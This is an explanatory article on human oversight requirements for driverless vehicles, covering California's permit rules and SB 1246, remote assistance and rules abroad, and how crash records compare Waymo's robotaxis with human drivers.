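# Human oversight requirements for autonomous vehicles and robots, and why people resist handing machines control

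## What human oversight of driverless vehicles consists of, and what the rules require

Autonomous vehicles are cars, trucks and buses that can drive themselves for some or all of a journey. The hardware and software that drive them are called the automated driving system. Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person approve, watch, correct or stop what that system does. The person may sit in the driver's seat, work at a screen in another state, or drive out to a stranded car to move it. The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these people, although their jobs have little in common.

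California has been the centre of testing and commercial service in the United States. Its legislature permitted tests with a driver on public roads in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) completed rules for driverless testing and service in April 2018, according to *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation. By September 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state.

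People still want a human involved when a vehicle has no driver. Firefighters want someone they can reach when a car blocks the road, and unions want someone on the payroll. Disputes about this person tend to confuse reliance, accountability and trust. Reliance concerns how far to depend on the machine, and crash records and experiments can help answer that. Accountability concerns who answers for harm, which the law has to settle. Trust concerns what people believe and feel about the machine, and it can change even if the machine and the law do not.

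### Levels, limits and kinds of control

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and most laws use its numbers. At Level 1, the car helps with steering or with speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system does the entire driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system can still prompt the person in the driver's seat to resume control, which is known as a takeover, so that person has to stay ready. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for vehicles that have left testing, uses the term "fallback-ready user" for this person.

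A Level 4 vehicle, such as a Waymo robotaxi, drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over while it is within them. If a sensor fails or fog sets in, the vehicle has to reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 5 vehicle has the same abilities but is not limited to set conditions.

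Many of the problems with driverless vehicles start when they stop in traffic. A car that halts in its lane may have avoided a collision but blocked a fire engine. So a vehicle that can drive without a human may still need one to get it out of the way, and most of the newer California rules address that need.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. In California, a manufacturer must name these conditions when it applies for a permit. Before it puts vehicles into service, it must also certify that the vehicles cannot operate in autonomous mode outside those conditions. A company that tests without drivers must apply again to add an area, a type of road or more hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15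 miles per hour. The limits matter to oversight because the claim that a Level 4 vehicle needs no driver holds only inside them.

Oversight also varies in what the person does and when. An approver gives consent before the machine acts. A supervisor watches the machine as it acts and steps in without being asked. An override lets a person stop the machine or take over from it, even if they weren't watching beforehand. For example, a firefighter who finds an empty car blocking a hydrant can use an override without having seen how the car got there. A law can therefore require an override in every vehicle without requiring anyone to supervise.

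### The people, and what each can do to the car

The on-board monitor, or safety driver, of a test car fully supervises it. California's testing rules require this person to sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the automated driving system, and be able to take over driving immediately at any time. The wheel and pedals are within reach, so the monitor can take complete control of the car. A robotaxi passenger does not supervise the car. Under the same rules, a passenger may summon the vehicle and enter a destination but does not monitor or drive it.

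A remote driver has much of the same power from a distance. The rules define the role as performing some or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. Because this work is a form of driving, the qualifications resemble those for a professional driver. The person must have held a valid licence for three years, have no more than one violation point, have had no at-fault crash in which someone was hurt, and have gone ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. Anyone who remotely drives a heavy truck must also follow the limits on working hours that apply in a cab and enrol in a drug and alcohol testing programme.

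Remote assistance differs from remote driving, though people often confuse the two in public debate. When a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant gives it information, advice or a revised goal, while the automated driving system continues to control the steering and brakes. In a typical case, a car would stop before an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and send its camera views to a person, who would indicate which gap is open. The car would then plan a path and drive it.

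Remote assistants in California do somewhat more than advise. They cannot steer the vehicle, but the state requires that they be able to immobilise it, bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, and make it move as an emergency official directs. The DMV requires them to have a valid driver's licence and training for each type of request they answer. The rule does not specify which country must have issued the licence, but the company must keep a record of where it was issued.

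Waymo's remote staff fit this description, by the company's own account. *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), by the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that Waymo uses remote personnel in other American states and in the Philippines, and that the company told Congress they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that about 70 are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43, although the committee's staff did not know how many of the vehicles were on the road at once.

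Nobody could supervise 43 cars in traffic at once, so the figure makes sense only if the cars request help when they need it. Working out how many assistants a fleet needs is then a queueing problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 3,000 cars requests one minute of help every hour. That is 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which would keep 50 people busy on average. If the traffic lights failed and a third of the cars requested help in the same minute, the company would need 1,000 people for that minute. A staff large enough for normal demand can be far too small when one cause stops many vehicles together, as a power cut in San Francisco did to Waymo's fleet in December 2025.

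The last of these people, the local incident technician, works for the company or a contractor and goes to the scene when a driverless vehicle crashes, stalls or blocks the way. What the technician can do depends partly on the vehicle. The Assembly committee's staff note that Waymo's cars have a built-in manual override, while the purpose-built vehicle from Zoox, another robotaxi company, has no steering wheel that could serve as one. Somebody has to tow such a vehicle, push it in neutral, or have a remote colleague tell it where to go. California law will not require companies to send anyone until July 2028. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the state's cities, complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that local emergency crews could end up having to resolve the situation themselves.

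### From supervised testing to paid service in California

Under the rules the California DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, every manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without a driver before applying for commercial deployment, according to the department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

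During supervised testing, the law requires a person in the driver's seat. A maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 supervised miles in autonomous mode, across its entire intended operating area, before it can apply to test without a driver. For low-speed vehicles, which reach no more than 25 miles per hour, the requirement is 10,000 miles.

Heavy trucks must complete much more testing. California banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from its roads until the April rules lifted the ban. Before driverless testing, a truck developer must complete 500,000 supervised test miles. Up to 400,000 of these may come from other states if the company submits the same reports that California would have required, and at least 100,000 must be within the intended operating area in California. The developer must then complete another 500,000 miles of driverless testing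 on the same terms, bringing the minimum to one million test miles before commercial service.

To move to driverless testing, the company must certify that its vehicles meet the description of Level 4 or Level 5. A Level 3 car does not qualify because it depends on a person in the driver's seat. In place of a person on board, the company needs a communication link that lets the vehicle request and receive help, a backup network, and a process that continuously monitors the vehicle and the link. It must explain what the vehicle will do if the link drops, and supply photographs of the screens, joysticks or keyboards that its remote staff use.

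The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must cover remote operations: what triggers a request for help, how fast people respond, which data they see, and the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the person. The DMV sets no minimum number of remote assistants. The company initially decides how many should be available, and it must describe how it makes that decision and how it assigns requests.

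The same standards for remote staff apply to paid service. To carry paying passengers, however, a robotaxi company needs a deployment permit from the DMV and then a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired transport. The April rules did not change the commission's requirements, as the law firm Covington & Burling notes in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

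Fewer companies have permission at each step. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, 36 companies could test with a driver in June 2026, and six could test without one. Three had permission for driverless deployment, and one more had permission to deploy a Level 3 car, which needs a person in the driver's seat. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance reports in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that only one company could operate commercially under the Public Utilities Commission's scheme.

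If a company's driverless vehicles give cause for concern, California's DMV can also order it to put a person back on board. Before 2026, the department's only sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. The new rules let it cut a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a test driver or support worker to ride in the vehicle under certain conditions. It can impose this requirement immediately if it has evidence of an imminent hazard.

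### Emergencies, and the bill that became SB 1246

Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers that operate vehicles without a human on board have had to keep a telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers, and answer it within 30 seconds. A 2024 statute, AB 1777, created this duty, and the April rules made it a permit condition. The vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach a person just as fast. Heavy goods trucks need the telephone line but not the voice device.

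The person who answers must know what the vehicle is doing and must be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs. Officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to a company's vehicles. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. These rules let the emergency services override a vehicle through a company employee, but they don't require anyone to have been watching the vehicle before the call.

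Senator Dave Cortese thought this was too little. The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored his bill, SB 1246, an early version of which treated remote workers almost like drivers. According to a summary by Senate Judiciary Committee staff, the version of 24 March 2026 would have required every remote driver, remote assistant and technician to be in the United States and hold a California licence. It would also have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, a technician at the scene within ten minutes, and an emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle.

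Industry groups replied that some stretches of California highway have more than 60 miles between exits. The sponsors relaxed the ten-minute limit before the bill left the Senate. Intermediate amendments, recorded in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, required arrival within 20 minutes at least 90 per cent of the time and eased the ratio to one worker for five vehicles. The May version that reached the Assembly dropped the fixed time and instead required the DMV to set maximum response times.

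In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended larger changes, including removing the ratio altogether. Its staff cited Bogg and Birrell's finding that people supervised best when they had five to seven automated vehicles, but added that higher ratios still appeared safe and that a number written into statute would soon be out of date. They preferred to see first how companies handled the 30-second rule. The staff also objected to the licence requirement, because only residents can obtain a California licence and the US Supreme Court has been sceptical of residency requirements for jobs. They further argued that remote assistants perform no part of the driving task.

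The objection to the ratio has some merit, because remote assistants answer requests rather than watch screens continuously. A fixed number of cars per person suits continuous monitoring. For answering requests, a better measure is how long a stranded vehicle waits, which a ratio affects only indirectly. But the 30-second rule covers calls from emergency officials, and does not by itself limit how long a stuck car may wait if nobody has called. Cortese's ratio would at least have left some spare capacity for days when unusually many cars need help.

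Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), changes nearly every numerical requirement that the March version would have imposed on the companies.

| Subject | Version of 24 March 2026 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Location of staff | United States, for remote drivers, remote assistants and technicians | United States, for remote drivers only |
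| Licence | California licence for all of them | Licence valid in California, of the right class, for remote drivers only |
| Staffing | One remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, or better | No ratio; enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents that need them |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch; DMV guidelines on reasonable arrival times |
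| Manual control | Emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle | No steering wheel; where a vehicle has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as directed, or shut it down |
| Obstruction | Removal within 5 minutes if the vehicle can drive, 30 if it needs a tow or field staff | Penalty where a vehicle obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician |

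In the preamble, the legislature kept a trace of the earlier bill by declaring that public safety requires people "remotely controlling or providing remote input" to vehicles to be in the United States, because distance can increase communication delays. The binding section, however, covers only remote drivers. As Waymo describes their work, its remote assistants in Manila provide input but do not drive the vehicles, so the arrangement can continue under the act.

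The act mainly adds a duty to send a technician to the scene. A company must do so immediately when it learns that a crash or other incident has left a vehicle immobile, blocking traffic or in need of on-site help, or when an emergency official or a 911 centre requests it. The technician must be authorised to deal with officials on the company's behalf and able to move or tow the vehicle. If a shared fault stops a substantial number of vehicles in one place, the company must tell the local authorities where they are and send technicians to those that its remote staff cannot recover.

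The act also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that the manufacturer has identified in its own planning. The party that pays for the capacity therefore also estimates how much is needed. The duty to respond immediately lapses if a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts the vehicle's connection. A long power cut could cause such a failure, and the technicians would then be the only people able to deal with the cars.

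City attorneys and county counsel can enforce the act by suing for up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), gives the heavier penalty as up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes after a technician is requested. That limit is the closest the act comes to a fixed arrival time, and it applies only to vehicles obstructing an emergency. Senator Dave Cortese had argued in a statement from his office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, that the law must ensure "a human being is there to respond, immediately". The act requires a human to answer and set out immediately, but it leaves the arrival time to DMV guidelines due by July 2028.

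### Washington, D.C., and the national rules

Some places still require a driver. In Washington, D.C., the Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012 requires a manual override and a person in the control seat who is ready to take over at any moment, even in a car that is allowed to drive empty in San Francisco.

Neither arrangement comes from federal law. In the United States, the federal government sets standards for the vehicle, and states decide who or what may drive it. State rules about a vehicle's controls can therefore conflict with federal law. A manufacturer in California must show that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption. The Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that federal law might override parts of SB 1246 as the bill then stood, including the approval of manual override designs.

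Congress has considered a national framework. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would allow certain autonomous vehicles to have no manual controls. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff examined that April would also override all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. The staff called it speculative whether the bill would become law.

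Germany gives the remote human a firmer legal position. Since a 2021 amendment, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if each has a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*), defined as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve driving manoeuvres. When the vehicle cannot go on without breaking a traffic rule, it stops, proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor's approval. The supervisor must also contact the passengers if the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition. The supervisor, a remote assistant in the terms used for California, does not have to watch the vehicle all the time.

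Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by defining a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that is safe only while someone watches it cannot be authorised as self-driving. Some authorised vehicles will still have a "user-in-charge", a person aboard who must take over when the system issues a proper demand, much like California's fallback-ready user. For journeys without such a person, the act provides for licensed operators. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

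China's Ministry of Transport has come closest to setting a fixed ratio of safety officers to vehicles. Its trial guidelines of December 2023 require a driver or safety officer aboard taxis with conditional or high automation. A city government may let fully automated taxis in designated areas use remote safety officers instead, with at least one officer for every three vehicles, the ratio Cortese began with.

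The United Nations has taken the opposite approach. In January 2026, a working party of its Economic Commission for Europe, where many governments agree vehicle standards, approved a draft global regulation on automated driving. The draft requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles are safe by submitting a safety case, having their safety management audited and reporting on vehicles in service. The standard for safety is a competent and careful human driver.

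### Where the law requires a person on board

California requires a person in the driver's seat of an autonomous vehicle in only three cases, though people often suppose that every driverless car must have someone watching and ready to take the wheel. In supervised testing, a monitor sits in the driver's seat. A Level 3 car also needs someone there, but that person can wait until prompted to take over. The DMV can also impose the requirement on a particular company as a restriction. Otherwise, neither driverless testing nor paid service requires a monitor on board, and Waymo routinely carries the public in California with the driver's seat empty and the state's permission.

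The rules for those later stages do require a company to have staff who can answer an official within 30 seconds and stop or move the car. From July 2028, the company must also send a technician. It must monitor the status of each vehicle continuously, which is the closest California comes to requiring a supervisor for a driverless car. But a person looking after 43 vehicles can learn from a status display that one has stopped, and could hardly see in time that another is about to hit something. Within its operating conditions, the automated driving system alone has the job of avoiding collisions.

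## What crash records show about driverless cars

Crash records are the most direct evidence of how well a driverless car avoids collisions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, used a different method and also found a much lower crash rate. These comparisons can help people judge how far to rely on driverless cars, but they cannot determine who is accountable for the crashes that still happen.

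### How the comparison works

A crash rate is the number of crashes over a given distance, usually per million miles. Researchers compare the driverless fleet's rate with the rate for human drivers, known as the human benchmark. If a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 10 million miles, its rate is 2 per million. If people driving on the same streets have a rate of 4 per million, the fleet's rate is 50 per cent lower. It is difficult to make sure that both rates cover the same kind of event.

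Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. For the first four years, the order covered almost any physical contact. Figures for human drivers come from police reports, and states generally ask drivers to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A raw comparison using data from those four years would therefore count even minor robotaxi contacts but only the human crashes that were reported to police.

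Researchers can adjust the human drivers' crash count upwards to allow for unreported crashes. If police hear of 68 in every 100 injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 gives the likely total, which is 47 per cent higher. Researchers can also compare only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag, or exclude the robotaxis' trivial incidents.

The comparison also has to match locations, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones and robotaxis work mostly where people want taxis. Waymo builds its benchmark from state crash and mileage records for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then weights each part of the city by its share of Waymo's own driving, so an area with a tenth of the fleet's miles makes up a tenth of the benchmark.

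A less obvious mistake is to compare human drivers' crashes per mile with robotaxis' crashed vehicles per mile. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fair benchmark counts each human-driven vehicle that crashes. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 in which human drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing robotaxis with the lower figure would make them look much worse than they are.

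### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's count covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval for Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
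| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The 95 per cent interval is the range of underlying crash rates consistent with the number of crashes observed, allowing for chance. Waymo plots its intervals on charts. The intervals in the table come from applying Waymo's method, the exact Poisson method, to the crash counts implied by the company's percentages. It is a standard method for counts of rare events.

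Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, where the benchmark for human drivers predicts 1,024, and about three crashes with serious injury or death, where it predicts 58. Three is few enough that a fleet averaging eight such crashes could have had only three by chance, though eight would still be about 86 per cent below the human figure. The count could also rise slightly, because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

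Waymo's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Reviewers have not examined the newest figures, but the company publishes its mileage, benchmark data and a list of the federal reports it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The results have held steady as the fleet has grown. Waymo's earlier figures, which run to December 2025, covered about 171 million miles and showed the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The cars drove another 100 million miles in the next six months.

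Driverless cars do best at junctions, where Waymo counts 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It counts 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

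### The Insurance Institute's recount

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human figures as the police recorded them and instead removed the robotaxis' minor incidents. They began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, because companies often file several updates on one crash and a contractor may report it again. They then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved nothing they considered a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with no usable description, which left 736.

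The three authors read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always answered yes if an airbag had deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they thought a report unlikely. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they disagreed.

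They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To avoid favouring the machines, they counted every maybe as a yes, which gave 159, or 22 per cent of the total.

This way of counting crashes is subjective, but the results agree reasonably well with other evidence. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68 per cent of the yes cases, 42 per cent of the maybes and 16 per cent of the noes. Jang (2026), in the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test and got a share of 26.8 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent in the IIHS study. If the higher share held for Waymo's driverless cars, their crash rate would rise by about a quarter but remain about 60 per cent below the human rate.

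Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage. Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, had 901,525 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

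| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.25 and 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.31 and 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.39 and 1.73 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 0 and 1.42 |
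| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 0.28 and 1.49 |

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, though this result is based on only two crashes. The study's result for crashes with cyclists is inconclusive. Waymo had three, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to almost four times higher.

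The study's design favours the human drivers in some ways. Teoh and Kidd made no allowance for crashes that human drivers never reported, and they counted every uncertain case against Waymo. The difference in roads may favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so the human drivers were probably covering more miles on fast roads, where crashes do more harm. The study is also not fully independent, because its mileage data come from Waymo and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such research with several of the company's researchers. But they chose a different benchmark and way of counting, and still found a large gap.

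### Why San Francisco and Austin stand out

In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, while the IIHS study found 35 per cent fewer crashes, a figure not limited to those causing injury. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a gap of 76 per cent, which is much closer to Waymo's figure.

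The rest of the difference comes mainly from the human benchmark, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in one study and 6.71 in the other. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy city streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland. They also warn that the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

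The gap for all crashes may be so small because San Francisco's police seldom record minor collisions. That would explain why injury crashes make up more than half of the human-driver crashes on record there, against 29 per cent in Phoenix and 43 per cent in Los Angeles. If so, the human total is too low, while the IIHS authors counted minor Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, and 35 per cent understates the difference. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the result, even though the outlet is critical of robotaxis.

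The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets its own count of injury crashes in San Francisco against the lower human rate. Waymo's count is 0.67 per million miles, higher than the IIHS count because it includes every alleged injury. That is still 47 per cent below the human rate of 1.27. The two figures cover different years and kinds of report, so this comparison does not estimate the true gap. But it suggests that the choice of benchmark affects how large Waymo's advantage is much more than whether it has one.

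Austin's result reflects how little Waymo had driven there. Its cars had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48 per cent below the human rate instead of 3 per cent above it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.25.

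### Empty seats, newer cars and better drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. In six of those 31, someone was hurt or it was unclear whether anyone was, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard.

If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, the total would rise from 21 to 29, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers on the same measure would fall from 75 to 66 per cent. By this rough estimate, empty seats explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

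Jang, who included every company that files federal reports, attributes more of the difference in injuries to empty cars. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises their figure to 44 per cent and closes about 42 per cent of the gap. The comparison covers only crashes that happened, so it cannot show how often the cars crash. Airbags offer another check on the effect of empty cars, because Waymo's fire whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is 82 per cent, the same as for injuries.

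Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, and a newer car might crash less no matter who drives it. Insurance claims have provided a test of this, and they also avoid the problem of police reporting because a claim depends on someone seeking compensation.

Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on both of the main studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with human drivers in the latest generation of cars,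 so the age of the vehicles explains very little of the difference.

The human benchmark is an average that also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would do better. Nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers cannot easily calculate a crash rate for them. Taxi and ride-hail drivers would be another useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison with early data from San Francisco and found that automated test cars with a safety driver aboard crashed about as often as human drivers. Whether a robotaxi should have to beat the average driver or a good one depends partly on how much safety people demand, which surveys and experiments have tried to measure.

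### What the record can show about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's 271.3 million miles may be too few to compare its record with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The national death rate, 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), would give three or four deaths. But that rate counts people killed instead of vehicles involved and covers every kind of road, so six is the better comparison.

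The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none, so the result is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes.

We can use the "rule of three" to work out how far a fleet must drive without a death before we can conclude that its death rate is below the human rate. If we expect λ events, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3. So if a fleet drives N miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its death rate is below 3/N. For 3/N to fall below the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, N has to be about 136 million miles.

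Waymo has driven twice that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions by 28 August 2026, none of them Waymo's fault:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, among them an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
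- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, by the company's account. Another vehicle then hit him and drove off, as Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025) relates from local reports.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

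The Dallas death came after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's count. That leaves two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about six. (Deaths also count as "serious injury or worse", so these two are probably among Waymo's three crashes in that category.)

A fleet that had fatal crashes at the human rate would have two or fewer over this distance about 6 per cent of the time. That result just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and a third fatal crash would have raised the figure to 15 per cent. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. Counting only deaths for which the robotaxi was at fault would make the company look better, but the comparison would require a human rate for at-fault deaths, which these crash records do not include.

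RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock foresaw the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that driving that far would take 100 test cars twelve and a half years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

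At its recent pace of almost 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. It has not met Kalra and Paddock's condition, because its record includes deaths. Their argument therefore still holds for fatal crashes, but no longer for injuries. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that researchers need fewer miles when events are common and the difference between two rates is large. After 71.1 million miles, Waymo had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 117, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

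But most of those miles came from a taxi service that was already carrying the public. Regulators had to decide whether to allow the cars on the road before this evidence existed, and they will have to do the same for the next company that applies.

### What the record leaves out

Waymo's results apply only to Waymo. The federal order requires other companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. They also identified ten crashes of Zoox vehicles, most or all of which may have had a person aboard. The researchers could not say whether either number was high for the distance driven.

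Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, after the study period, and at first had an employee in the passenger seat. Comparing its crash reports with Waymo's would require matching mileage figures that separate supervised from driverless miles. Driverless trucks have no comparable record either, and their long motorway journeys differ greatly from taxi trips.

Jang offers limited evidence about the other companies by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers are as likely to hit the vehicle in front as to be hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Without Waymo, the figure is 14, but with an interval from 0 to 45. The other companies' cars also seem to rarely hit the vehicle in front, though they could still crash often in other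 ways.

Neither comparison includes freeways, and that gap matters more now. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California has barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company has suspended freeway driving everywhere. A good record on city streets cannot show whether the ban was justified.

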